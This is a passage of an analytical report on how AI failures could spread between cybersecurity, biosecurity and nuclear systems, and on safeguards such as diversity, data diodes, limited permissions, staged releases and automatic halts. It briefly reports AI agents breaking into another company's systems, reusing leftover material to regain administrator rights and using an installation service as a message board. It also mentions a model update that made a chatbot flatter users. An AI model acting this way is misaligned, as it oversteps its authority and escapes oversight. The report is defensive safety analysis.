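The games are more useful as a warning about testing AI advisers. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in only 17% of its games without a deadline, and lost all of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Still, a military that had tested this model only in exercises without a deadline would have misjudged how it would behave in a crisis with minutes left.

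At least one accident happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not know that the move was unintended. In one of GPT-5.2's two cases, the model had chosen strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. An AI error that changed what a country's forces did could mislead the other side in the same way, even if the country's own leaders knew within minutes that it was a mistake.

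### Could AI prevent false alarms?

The three historical alarms came from older technology, and AI might have helped with each. Software that compared the warning with the raw sensor data could have flagged the 1979 error in seconds. A fairly simple program could have detected in 1980 that the reported number of missiles was changing erratically. A modern image classifier, trained on years of satellite pictures, might well have identified sunlight on clouds in 1983. If AI also processed the data faster, the officers and the president would have more of the half hour to think.

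People who run a warning system would be foolish to ignore these advantages, but how much AI helps depends heavily on how it is connected to everything else.

Data simulating an attack caused the 1979 alarm. A model trained to recognise attacks would also have had to learn from simulations, because there has never been a large nuclear attack. Given only the data on the screens, the model would probably have confirmed the warning with high confidence. It would have been useful only if it also had access to the sensors.

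An example with invented figures shows how sharing a model between two sensors can cancel the benefit of using AI. Suppose satellites raise one false alarm a year, and radars would wrongly confirm one in a thousand of those. Both sensors would then support the same false alarm about once in 1,000 years. If AI cuts the satellites' false alarms to one every ten years and the radars remain fully independent, this falls to about once in 10,000 years. But if the same model also interprets the radar data, and 1% of its false satellite alarms come from mistakes it also makes with the radar data, it happens about once in 900 years. The tenfold improvement is lost, although tests of the satellites alone would still show that the AI had succeeded.

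Fewer false alarms could also weaken the kind of doubt that helped Petrov, who distrusted his system partly because it was new and unreliable. With one false alarm every ten years and, say, a one in a thousand chance of a real attack in any year, false alarms would still outnumber real ones by a hundred to one. But an officer who had never seen a false alarm might assume the first one was real.

A filter that dismisses more reflections as false alarms may also dismiss a real missile. A military could reduce this problem by letting AI flag a warning as doubtful but not delete it. Officers would see the original reading along with the reasons to distrust it. If the AI were wrong, they would lose some time but no information.

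Governments may automate nuclear systems for reasons other than accuracy. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that wants to deter an attack might therefore prefer the more dangerous design. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, so that its forces could strike back if an attack killed the leadership, though its designers kept human officers in the launch process. Payne also cites Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, who has warned about machines that act faster than people can deliberate. If two rivals both use AI to save time, each may feel obliged to use that time to act sooner.

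### Nuclear power plants

Nearly all the uses of AI that nuclear plant owners have made public are advisory, meaning that a person reads the result and decides what to do. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has installed a generative AI tool that helps staff search its technical documents. Other plants use machine learning to detect from vibrations or temperatures that a pump is wearing out, or to sort the thousands of problem reports that workers file each year.

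The reactor protection system is separate from all of this. It shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure or power crosses a fixed limit. A typical design has four channels, each with its own sensors, and the reactor shuts down if any two detect a problem. In most pressurised water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The protection system only has to cut power to the electromagnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction. The fuel still needs cooling for a long time afterwards, and other safety systems provide it.

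American design rules require that the protection system still be able to work if the ordinary control system fails. The isolation that kept the Slammer worm out of the protection system at Davis-Besse would also restrict an AI tool. The tool may read the reactor's pressure over a one-way link, but it would have no way to change the protection system's limits.

There are good reasons to keep AI out of the protection system itself. Engineers can test a fixed limit thoroughly by feeding in values on either side of it. They cannot test a neural network on every combination of readings, and the combinations that matter most are ones that no plant has ever recorded. If all four channels used the same model, they could also fail together, as backup pumps can when they share a fault. If each channel missed one problem in 1,000, and 1% of those misses affected every channel, the reactor would fail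 to shut down in about one problem in 100,000, compared with one in 250 million if the channels failed independently. Plants with digital protection systems already face this risk with ordinary software, and many have a simpler backup that works differently.

An AI error could more plausibly enter a plant through maintenance. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, workers had left two valves closed, which cut off the backup water supply to both steam generators. The operators did not notice until eight minutes into the accident. An AI tool could cause a similar fault by drafting a maintenance procedure with a wrong setting. If technicians followed that procedure on all four channels of the protection system, every channel would have the same wrong setting, even though the system itself contained no AI. Plants can catch such errors by, for example, working on one channel at a time and testing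 each afterwards. These checks should work as well for a model's mistake as for a person's, but they would work less well if the same tool had also written the test.

AI could also mislead operators during an emergency. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes at Three Mile Island. A tool that picked out the important ones might have saved the core, but if it had picked the wrong ones, it could have made the confusion worse. The automatic shutdown would not depend on such a tool. But at Three Mile Island the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and the damage came later, after the operators had reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

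## Could one failure cross from cybersecurity to biosecurity or nuclear systems?

A failure could pass between these fields by at least four routes. Two fields may rely on the same component. An intruder may use access stolen in one field to get into another, or corrupt data that the other relies on. False information from one field may prompt people in another to act. An emergency in one field may exhaust the people another field needs. There is some evidence for each route, but no public case involves all three fields.

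### Routes between the fields

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in a shared model can reach several sectors at once. Nobody seems to have published a list of the models inside security products, DNA screening tools and military software, so outsiders cannot tell whether one model is already used in all three. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, argues that individual firms cannot see or remove such a dependency on their own. A bank knows who supplies its own tools but not what its competitors' tools run on. A DNA company and a military intelligence office have even less reason to share this information with each other.

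Stolen access usually spreads through connections people set up for convenience, like the consultant's line that let the Slammer worm into Davis-Besse. It can also cause physical damage. In October 2026, hackers took remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Laboratories and vaccine stores also depend on refrigeration, though there is no report that this attack affected any.

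False information can spread without any connection between computers. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo, which a firewall would not have stopped, spread through reports and briefings. Similarly, a false report of an outbreak could lead a government to close a border or put its forces on alert.

Exhaustion is slower and easier to overlook. Suppose a hospital group's security team can make ten repairs a day. It can keep up with nine new repairs a day, but if AI tools find more flaws and the number rises to twelve, the team will be 60 repairs behind after a month, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Google warned in November 2026 that attackers were also using AI to read software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed, and build an attack on it. Security teams then have to install each update before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

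### An outage on an isolated network

On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost the use of NSANet, its internal network for sharing classified information. NSANet does not connect to the public internet. The agency blamed "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that repairs made after the PHP alert in October had left some systems unable to restart properly, including at the NSA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). If he was right, the repair of a PHP flaw that AI had helped to find caused an outage on one of the most isolated networks in the American government. The agency's own staff would have brought the repair onto that network, so the failure could reach it without an attacker.

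This is the closest known case to a failure crossing from ordinary cybersecurity to nuclear systems, but it falls well short of that. The NSA produces codes used to authenticate nuclear orders, and there is no public sign that the outage affected that work. The only evidence linking the outage to PHP is one official's remark. The agency's statement does not mention PHP, though it is compatible with the remark because installing a patch is maintenance.

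Outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and Marriott all fell within the same week. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that the outages were probably unconnected but might have stemmed from the same weaknesses.

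Testing Marlin's claim requires knowing how often such outages normally happen, and nobody has given that figure. If 1,000 organisations are large enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one every four years on average, about five will happen each week by chance. People notice the cluster only once somebody starts counting. However, the flight stoppage was the longest nationwide one in 25 years, so not all of these events were routine.

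Senator Mark Warner suggested that the outages came from rushed repairs, rather than from coincidence or an attack. On this explanation, AI is finding flaws in many systems at once, and organisations are hurrying to fix them on systems that were not built for such rapid change. If so, the outages would share a cause, but none would have caused the next. This fits Clayton's account of the NSA, but Microsoft traced its outage to a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, before the PHP alert.

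### Entanglement

An attack on a conventional military system can look like preparation for nuclear war if nuclear forces also use that system. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, has studied this problem, which he calls entanglement. Carnegie also uses the word for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and for nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support.

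American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and their data helps missile defences shoot down the conventional missiles. In a conventional war, China or Russia would therefore have a strong reason to attack the satellites, even if it didn't intend to use nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington might conclude from the attack that a nuclear strike was coming. Acton (2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation Through Entanglement*.

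The same attack could also pressure American leaders to escalate. The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying enemy weapons before they are launched. Leaders who were losing their warning and communication systems might fear that this option would be gone by the time the war turned nuclear, and escalate while they still had it. Acton thinks a damage-limitation operation would almost certainly fail, but he doubts that political leaders would fully understand that.

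A network intrusion is harder to interpret than a missile fired at a satellite. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three mistakes a government could make. It might confuse spying with an attack, because analyzing malware takes time and the access used for spying would work equally well for sabotage. It might assume that malware that had spread accidentally from a conventional network was aimed at nuclear forces. It might also blame the country it was confronting for someone else's intrusion.

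The United States made the last of these mistakes in February 1998, when it discovered intruders in its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. In other cases, there may be no intruder at all. Acton points out that operators may be tempted to blame a cyberattack for an equipment failure if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

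AI agents could make accidental spread and misattribution more likely. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody has reported a military's agents straying into a rival's warning network in the same way, but if that happened, the rival might have to respond before anyone knew who had sent the agents or why.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* takes a more relaxed view. It notes that countries have struck systems with both nuclear and conventional uses without starting a nuclear war, and suggests that entanglement may deter attacks by making them seem too risky. The war in Ukraine supports the first point. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could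 hardly have mistaken the strikes for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. That mistake would have been much more likely if the United States had carried out the same strikes.

### One flaw in three tools

Suppose a hospital, a DNA screening service and an intelligence agency use tools built on the same foundation model. The hospital's tool sorts suspicious files, the screening service's tool checks customers' documents, and the agency's tool summarises intercepted messages. The model's developer then releases an update that makes the model too likely to treat reassuring statements in its input as true.

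The hospital's tool now passes a malicious file because a note inside calls it an authorised test. The screening tool accepts a letter claiming a safety committee has approved an order. The intelligence tool reports a rumour as confirmed because the message containing it says so.

| Link | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| All three tools use the same model | Conjectured | Suppliers disclose their models, and one organisation picks another |
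| An update makes the model too trusting, and tests miss it | Observed in a public chatbot | Release in stages, with quick withdrawal |
| The flaw affects all three tasks | Shown in an experiment, but on other tasks | A check that uses ordinary software or a different model |
| Something dangerous reaches each tool before the repair | Observed for malicious files, conjectured for the other two together | Sequence screening of the DNA order, and an analyst who reads the original message |
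| One organisation's failure harms another | Conjectured | Separate accounts and networks |

The chatbot was ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release, and the company withdrew the update within days.

The evidence that a flaw can carry over from one task to another comes from the experiments on models that produced insecure code. Customers may weaken the effect by adapting the model to their own work. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes measuring this for insurers by comparing their models' errors again after each insurer has trained its copy on its own claims. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for the three tools here.

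A serious weakness in the scenario is that a dangerous DNA order would have to arrive before the flaw is repaired. Malicious files reach hospitals all the time, but dangerous DNA orders seem to be rare. If they reach a supplier only as often as Twist Bioscience has referred orders to law enforcement, the chance of one arriving in a given week is below 1%, so a flaw repaired within a week would probably do no harm at the supplier. An attacker who knew about the flaw could place an order before the repair, but would also have to get past the check on the DNA sequence itself.

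Even if every link except the last held, the result would be three separate failures with a common cause. It would become a cascade if, for instance, the DNA supplier used the same security tool as the hospital, the tool missed an intruder, and the intruder placed an order through a trusted university's account. That would connect cybersecurity and biosecurity. It is harder to see how either failure could worsen the intelligence agency's mistake, unless someone was deliberately coordinating all three.

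### An outage during a crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are close to war, and one of them has an outbreak of a serious lung infection. A faulty update disables email and data services at most of its civilian hospitals. The military hospitals use another network and keep reporting.

An AI tool writes the daily health summary for the country's leaders. It correctly reports that most of the new cases on record are at military bases, but leaves out that most civilian hospitals sent no figures. A natural outbreak now looks to the leaders like a biological attack on their forces. The update has also cut some of the links that carry missile warnings. Another AI summary reports that no launches have been detected, without mentioning that several sensors have stopped sending data. When officers discover the missing data, the leaders suspect that the enemy is disabling their warning system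 before an attack. They put their nuclear forces on alert, and the other country sees it.

| Link | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| One outage disrupts many hospitals | Observed | Reporting by telephone or on paper |
| Missing reports distort the outbreak figures | Observed | A count of hospitals that reported, printed beside the total |
| The same outage cuts warning communications | Conjectured | Backup links that use different equipment |
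| AI summaries leave out the gaps | Conjectured | A list of silent sources that the model cannot edit |
| Leaders mistake an accident for an attack | Observed, without nuclear consequences | Time to investigate, and a direct line to the other government |
| The alert leads to the use of nuclear weapons | Conjectured | Leaders on both sides who wait |

Computer failures have already disrupted communication in health services and distorted outbreak figures. During the Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026, staff in British hospitals, GP surgeries and community health services could not use email or other systems for sharing patient information, according to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*. In autumn 2020, health officials in England left 15,841 Covid cases out of the daily totals over about a week because a data file had reached its maximum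 size. The published figures looked plausible, and contact tracers were late in reaching people who had been exposed.

Nuclear communications fail for ordinary reasons too. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut an American base in Wyoming off from normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about an hour. But that fault had nothing to do with hospitals, and a failure linking hospitals to nuclear communications has no precedent. A military could interrupt this scenario by keeping its warning links on separate equipment with separate updates. Its leaders would still have a misleading health summary, but working sensors would show them that nobody was attacking.

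The claim about AI summaries would be easy to test. Researchers could remove half of the hospitals from an old set of outbreak figures, ask several models for a summary, and count how many of the summaries mention the gap. They should give the same task to people, because a tired official might also fail to mention it. The closest known case is the intelligence report on the Chinese ship.

### How much research is there on this?

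In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They screened 250 sources, kept 226 and sorted them into five topics, placing some sources under several. Of the 226, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23, about a tenth, dealt with how failures spread between systems.

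The researchers acknowledge that "empirical evidence remains sparse" on such cascades, and they say this is because cascades are hard to observe and confirm. They also caution that their counts measure how much people have published, not how often incidents happen.

The review describes four ways AI could help a failure spread. AI software may connect systems that have no physical link. It may pass on a disturbance faster than people can respond. Several operators may depend on one compromised model. Automatic protective systems may also make a disturbance worse by reacting to one another, which resembles the example of three hospitals whose security tools block the same booking service. These mechanisms are reasonable, but the support for them is thin. Thapa and colleagues cite only one paper for the claim about speed, and it argues that military AI agents threaten critical infrastructure.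 Their own worked example, in which a compromised assistant gives bad advice to a power grid operator, is invented.

The review also covers energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance, but not nuclear weapons or biosecurity. Its search ended in January 2026, before the incident at Hugging Face and the November outages. It shows how little anyone has tested, but it cannot show whether a failure could cross between cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear systems.

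Campaigners who worry about all three fields have also mostly treated them separately. Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* describes how AI could worsen biological and chemical, cyber, and nuclear threats, with separate policy recommendations for each. Its closest example of a risk that crosses fields is that AI could make nuclear arsenals more vulnerable to cyberattack.

### Reasons to doubt a cascade

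Sceptics can point out that the most dangerous systems are isolated. Three Russian experts quoted by Acton, including a former general in the country's missile forces, argued that Russia's nuclear command systems are probably not vulnerable to cyberattack because they are isolated. Nautilus Institute's *CYBER OPERATIONS AND NUCLEAR WEAPONS* likewise stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to NC3 and control it secretly.

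Acton replies that perfect isolation is difficult and that some countries have not attempted it. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these link the nuclear and conventional command systems. The United States also uses some of the same warning and communication systems for both. Even the Russian experts made an exception for the radio links to warning satellites, which they thought more vulnerable. Isolation is still probably the best protection against an intruder, but it is much weaker against a faulty update that staff install or a false report that they believe.

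Militaries, hospitals and DNA companies buy from different suppliers under different rules, which is another obstacle to a shared failure. However, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that using several suppliers does not reduce the risk from a foundation model that they all use. Separate buying can still help by accident. If a military takes a year to approve a new version, a bad update will reach hospitals long before it reaches the military, and somebody will probably have fixed it before the military installs it. The delay does not help with a flaw already in the older version.

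The organisations may also use different models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that even a single developer maintains several families of models that fail in different ways. But it also lists weaknesses that could affect many developers at once, including poisoned training data, prompt injections that copy themselves from agent to agent, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. A hospital and a DNA company could both be exposed to a flaw in that protocol, even if their models were unrelated.

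Finally, people working between these systems can stop a failure from spreading. Officers caught the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, and officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. These cases support the sceptics, but the checks depended on an unaffected source and enough time to consult it. Exhausted staff lack that time, and an AI summary that replaces the original reports can leave them without an unaffected source.

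The sceptics' case against a single chain of failures through all three fields is much stronger than the case for it, because every version of the chain needs several links that nobody has observed. Their case against a failure crossing between two fields is weaker. NotPetya interrupted vaccine production, and a repair to website software may have disabled a classified network, even though the systems involved would ordinarily be considered separate.

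### Why multiplying guesses doesn't help

The probability of the second scenario can't be estimated reliably by multiplying the probabilities of its six links, because there is no data for half of them. If each link has a 10% chance, the whole chain has a chance of one in a million. An equally defensible guess of 20% per link gives about one in 16,000, which is 64 times higher.

The multiplication also assumes that the links are independent, but a crisis could make them all more likely at once. Suppose one day in ten is a bad day, with exhausted staff and overloaded systems. Each link has a 55% chance of happening on a bad day and a 5% chance on other days. The average for each link is still 10%, but the chance of the whole chain is about one in 360, nearly 3,000 times the first answer. Backup pumps that share a fault pose the same problem. A correct calculation would need the probability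 of each link given that the earlier ones had happened, and nobody has measured those probabilities.

This scenario is also only one of many. Its probability could be low while the total risk is high, because the estimate would leave out chains that nobody has thought of. Even if this chain were likely, removing one link would not make the world safe. Sienicki and Sienicki trace possible pathways to disaster without estimating a probability of extinction. This is less satisfying than a number, but it shows where evidence is missing and which barrier deserves attention.

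### From disruption to catastrophe

A failure can be widespread without being a global catastrophe. The 2003 blackout and NotPetya mainly damaged services, which people could restore because they still had skills, spare equipment and neighbouring regions to draw on.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims a disaster would cause extinction must explain why efforts to intervene, adapt and preserve life would all fail, as well as how the harm would begin. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, so some can adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. They apply a similar test to the permanent collapse of civilisation, which requires people to lose the ability to rebuild, not just suffer terribly for a decade.

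Despite this, the scenarios are worth taking seriously, mainly because they could lead to nuclear war or the spread of a contagious disease. Restoring the computers ends a blackout or a banking failure, but it does not recall a missile or cure an infection. Both scenarios would need further steps to cause such harm. In the first, someone would have to turn a missed DNA order into a working pathogen that spreads between people, and health agencies would have to fail to contain it. In the second, a leader would have to order a nuclear attack based on a misreading, and officers would have to carry it out before anyone corrected the error.

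## Which safeguards keep failures from spreading, and how well do they work?

In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, use the accident to argue for defence in depth, which means having enough layers of protection that, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts it, "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

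A single accident defeated three of the bomb's safeguards. When judging a system, it is therefore more useful to look for single events that could defeat several safeguards at once than to count the safeguards.

### Programs written separately

N-version programming is the purest form of diversity in software. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two out of three programs will rarely be wrong on the same input.

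*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

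The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and students who had never met made the same mistakes on them. The shared specification may have contributed too, though Shape of Code reports no known published study that tested this.

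In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each model to write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

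Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them, especially when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in models from different companies.

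Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. Across every possible group of three programs, voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, their totals suggest that voting did little about the shared mistake. The totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs, which would account for about 157 of the 387 failures and nearly all of the 131 that remain after voting. The rest of the 387 came mainly from one very poor program, which any two better ones could outvote. By the same reckoning, a randomly chosen program had a 37.5% chance of containing the shared mistake, and a random group of three had a 31% chance of voting for it.

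Voting therefore protects well against a mistake in one program but poorly against a mistake that many programs share. None of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have done better alone than many of the groups. But buyers could not have identified these programs from the 200-case test, because all 48 programs had passed it.

Testing also cannot settle whether very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 100,000. If their failures are independent, both programs will fail on one input in 10 billion, and a researcher would need tens of billions of tests to check. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

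### What nuclear regulators require

Under a 1993 policy, the NRC requires a company that wants to install digital reactor protection to assume that one software fault has disabled a safety function in every channel at once. The company must then show that the plant would cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If it would not, the company must provide another way to perform the function and explain why the same fault is unlikely to affect it. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that do not depend on the digital system.

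Safeguards and their backups could fail together even before controls were digital. In February 1983, automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, because a circuit breaker that should have cut power to the control rods stuck, and so did its backup. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. The following year, the NRC required plants of this type to have equipment, separate from the shutdown system and of a different design, that would stop the turbine and start the backup supply of cooling water.

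A second system costs money to buy, test and maintain, and it can act when it isn't needed. The nuclear industry has long complained that the 1993 policy makes digital upgrades slow and expensive. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners agreed to let companies justify other solutions with risk estimates in some cases. This seems reasonable for minor functions, but it again requires estimating how often the software will fail everywhere at once.

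The older approach suits AI better because nobody has those estimates for AI. An organisation that uses two AI products built on the same foundation model should assume that both will give the same wrong answer at the same time, and ask what would still catch the error. A different brand name, interface or set of instructions should not count as protection. A different model should count as some protection, but the geometry mistake is a reason to give it little weight.

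Two checks are more likely to fail separately if they use different information. Guidance written for the NRC in 1994 lists six kinds of diversity, one of which is measuring different things. A plant might detect the same accident from a rise in either pressure or temperature, so a fault in how the software handles pressure would not necessarily hide it. Similarly, a DNA supplier can screen both the sequence and the customer. Two tools that both screen the sequence are less diverse, even if different companies wrote them.

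### Restricted connections

Power grids provide some of the best evidence that segmentation works. Quebec trades power with its neighbours, but most of the province kept its electricity during the 2003 blackout. It is connected to them by direct-current lines, which carry only as much power as their operators set, so a disturbance on one side does not automatically pull power from the other.

Texas has only a few similar links to the rest of the United States. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down many of the state's power plants, and the links could replace only a small part of the lost supply. More than four million homes and businesses lost power. Neighbouring grids were short of electricity too, so bigger links would have solved only part of the problem. Still, isolating a system to keep failures out also limits the help it can get from outside.

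The strictest way to restrict a computer network is with a one-way link, like those nuclear plants use to isolate their safety systems. In a common design called a data diode, a light at one end of an optical fibre sends data to a detector at the other, and there is no equipment to send anything back.

A diode's protection depends on which way it points. An intelligence agency may want documents to enter its secret network and nothing to leave, so it points the diode inward. This stops an AI tool inside the network from sending secrets out through the link, but it doesn't stop someone from sending in a document that contains a prompt injection or false information.

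Data diodes are also inconvenient. The receiver cannot request a missing message again, so the sender may have to transmit everything several times. If the link only carries data out, staff have to bring software updates in by another route, which can also let malware in. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet. It probably arrived on a USB drive.

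### Limited authority

An AI agent can also cross a barrier by using permissions it was given, so those permissions need limits. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has only the access its task requires, reaches its tools through an intermediary that can refuse requests, and needs human approval for important steps. Operators must also be able to reverse its actions. Security engineers already apply these sensible rules to people and ordinary software, but the review does not test them on AI.

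A numerical limit can be useful even if nobody knows how the AI will go wrong. The hospital group's security tool, for example, could disconnect any of its 5,000 computers. If the tool may disconnect only 20 an hour without approval, a false alarm affecting all of them will disconnect 20 before somebody has to look at it. But the same limit would make the tool nearly useless against an attack as fast as NotPetya. The group could set a high limit for office computers and a low one for those on the wards.

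Permissions should also expire. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left behind material that agents in a later test used to regain administrator rights. A password that works for an hour is much less useful to an intruder than one that works until somebody cancels it. However, an agent with expiring permissions will sometimes stop in the middle of a legitimate job, and staff may respond by giving it permanent ones.

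Segmentation usually weakens this way, through exceptions that are each convenient and look harmless, like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse. An organisation can find some of these exceptions by regularly comparing the connections on its network with the ones it has approved. It is harder to find a route that nobody thinks of as a connection, such as the software-installation service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

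### Staged release

After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages. If the first stage covers 1% of eight million machines, a fault that crashes every machine it reaches will crash 80,000 instead of eight million.

A fault that affects only a few machines is harder to catch. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one crash is only about 10% in a first group of 100 machines, but over 99% in a group of 5,000. The group also has to resemble the machines updated later. A company that always starts with new laptops in its technology department may learn nothing about the old computers in its factories.

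Waiting between stages doesn't help if the fault causes no visible trouble. A screening tool that has started to pass dangerous DNA orders will seem to work normally, perhaps even better than before, because fewer customers complain. To catch this, its owner has to send it test orders with known answers. For a tool that writes summaries, staff could run the old and new versions on the same documents and read the documents on which their summaries differ.

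Staged rollouts are harder to justify for urgent security patches, because the machines patched last stay exposed longer. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with a flaw that attackers are already using, and staging the patch would leave most of them unprotected for a day. If attackers break into 2% of unprotected servers a day, they would breach about 200 during the delay. If the patch has a 1% chance of crashing all 10,000, installing it everywhere at once would crash 100 servers on average, so the company should probably do that. If attackers break into only 0.1% a day, they would breach about ten servers during the delay, and staging is better.

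This comparison treats a crash and a break-in as equally bad, which they seldom are. It also treats a small chance of losing every server the same as the certain loss of a few. A hospital that cannot function with all its computers down should give that small chance more weight than it gets in an average.

Companies can reduce the conflict by making each stage last an hour instead of a day, or by blocking the known attacks while they test the patch. Cloudflare's filtering rules blocked attacks this way during the PHP emergency, but its December 2025 outage shows that hurried protections need testing too.

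Customers of a hosted AI model may not control when it is updated. Some developers offer dated versions, so a customer can stay on the old model while testing its replacement. Until the customer switches, it misses any improvements in the new version, including security fixes, and it has to switch eventually because developers retire old models. Even so, organisations that switch on different days are less likely to suffer from the same bad update at once.

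### Automatic halts

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The two federal market regulators reported that September that a large investor's computer program had begun selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The value of these contracts depends on an index of 500 large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

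High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. Each program followed its own rules, and together they pushed the price down.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds because it detected that further orders could cause a much steeper fall. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers time to return, but this is a single case, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

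Many shares kept falling because the pause covered only one contract on one exchange. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, including some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Markets can undo some mistakes this way, but a DNA supplier cannot cancel a delivery that a customer has already used.

Trading halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 automatic pauses in trading of individual American shares and funds made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before the markets closed. On the rule's fourth day, trading ended less than half an hour after it began, and the regulator withdrew the rule.

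For an AI system, the obvious trigger is unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in the number of accounts it locks. Xing and Lin also suggest checkpoints, where the system passes a model's output to a person if the model is too uncertain. This may catch some errors, but not those the model makes confidently. It also helps to count the system's actions separately, because that count doesn't depend on how confident the model is.

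Stopping a system is safe only if the interruption does no harm. A DNA supplier can hold its orders for a day, but a missile-warning system has to run continuously. If it stops for ten minutes, its officers may miss a real launch, and an adversary may notice that they cannot detect one.

The military could stop the AI and keep the rest of the warning system running. For this to work, officers would always have to receive the original satellite and radar readings by a path the AI does not control. Their screens would also have to distinguish "no launches detected" from "no data received".

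An enemy who knew what triggered the halt might set it off just before an attack, so the officers would need to practise judging warnings without the AI. Xing and Lin describe a related idea, "graceful degradation", in which an agent under strain switches to simpler, more cautious methods. But it is unclear what counts as cautious in missile warning, because ignoring a real attack and reporting a false one could both be disastrous.

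### Human approval

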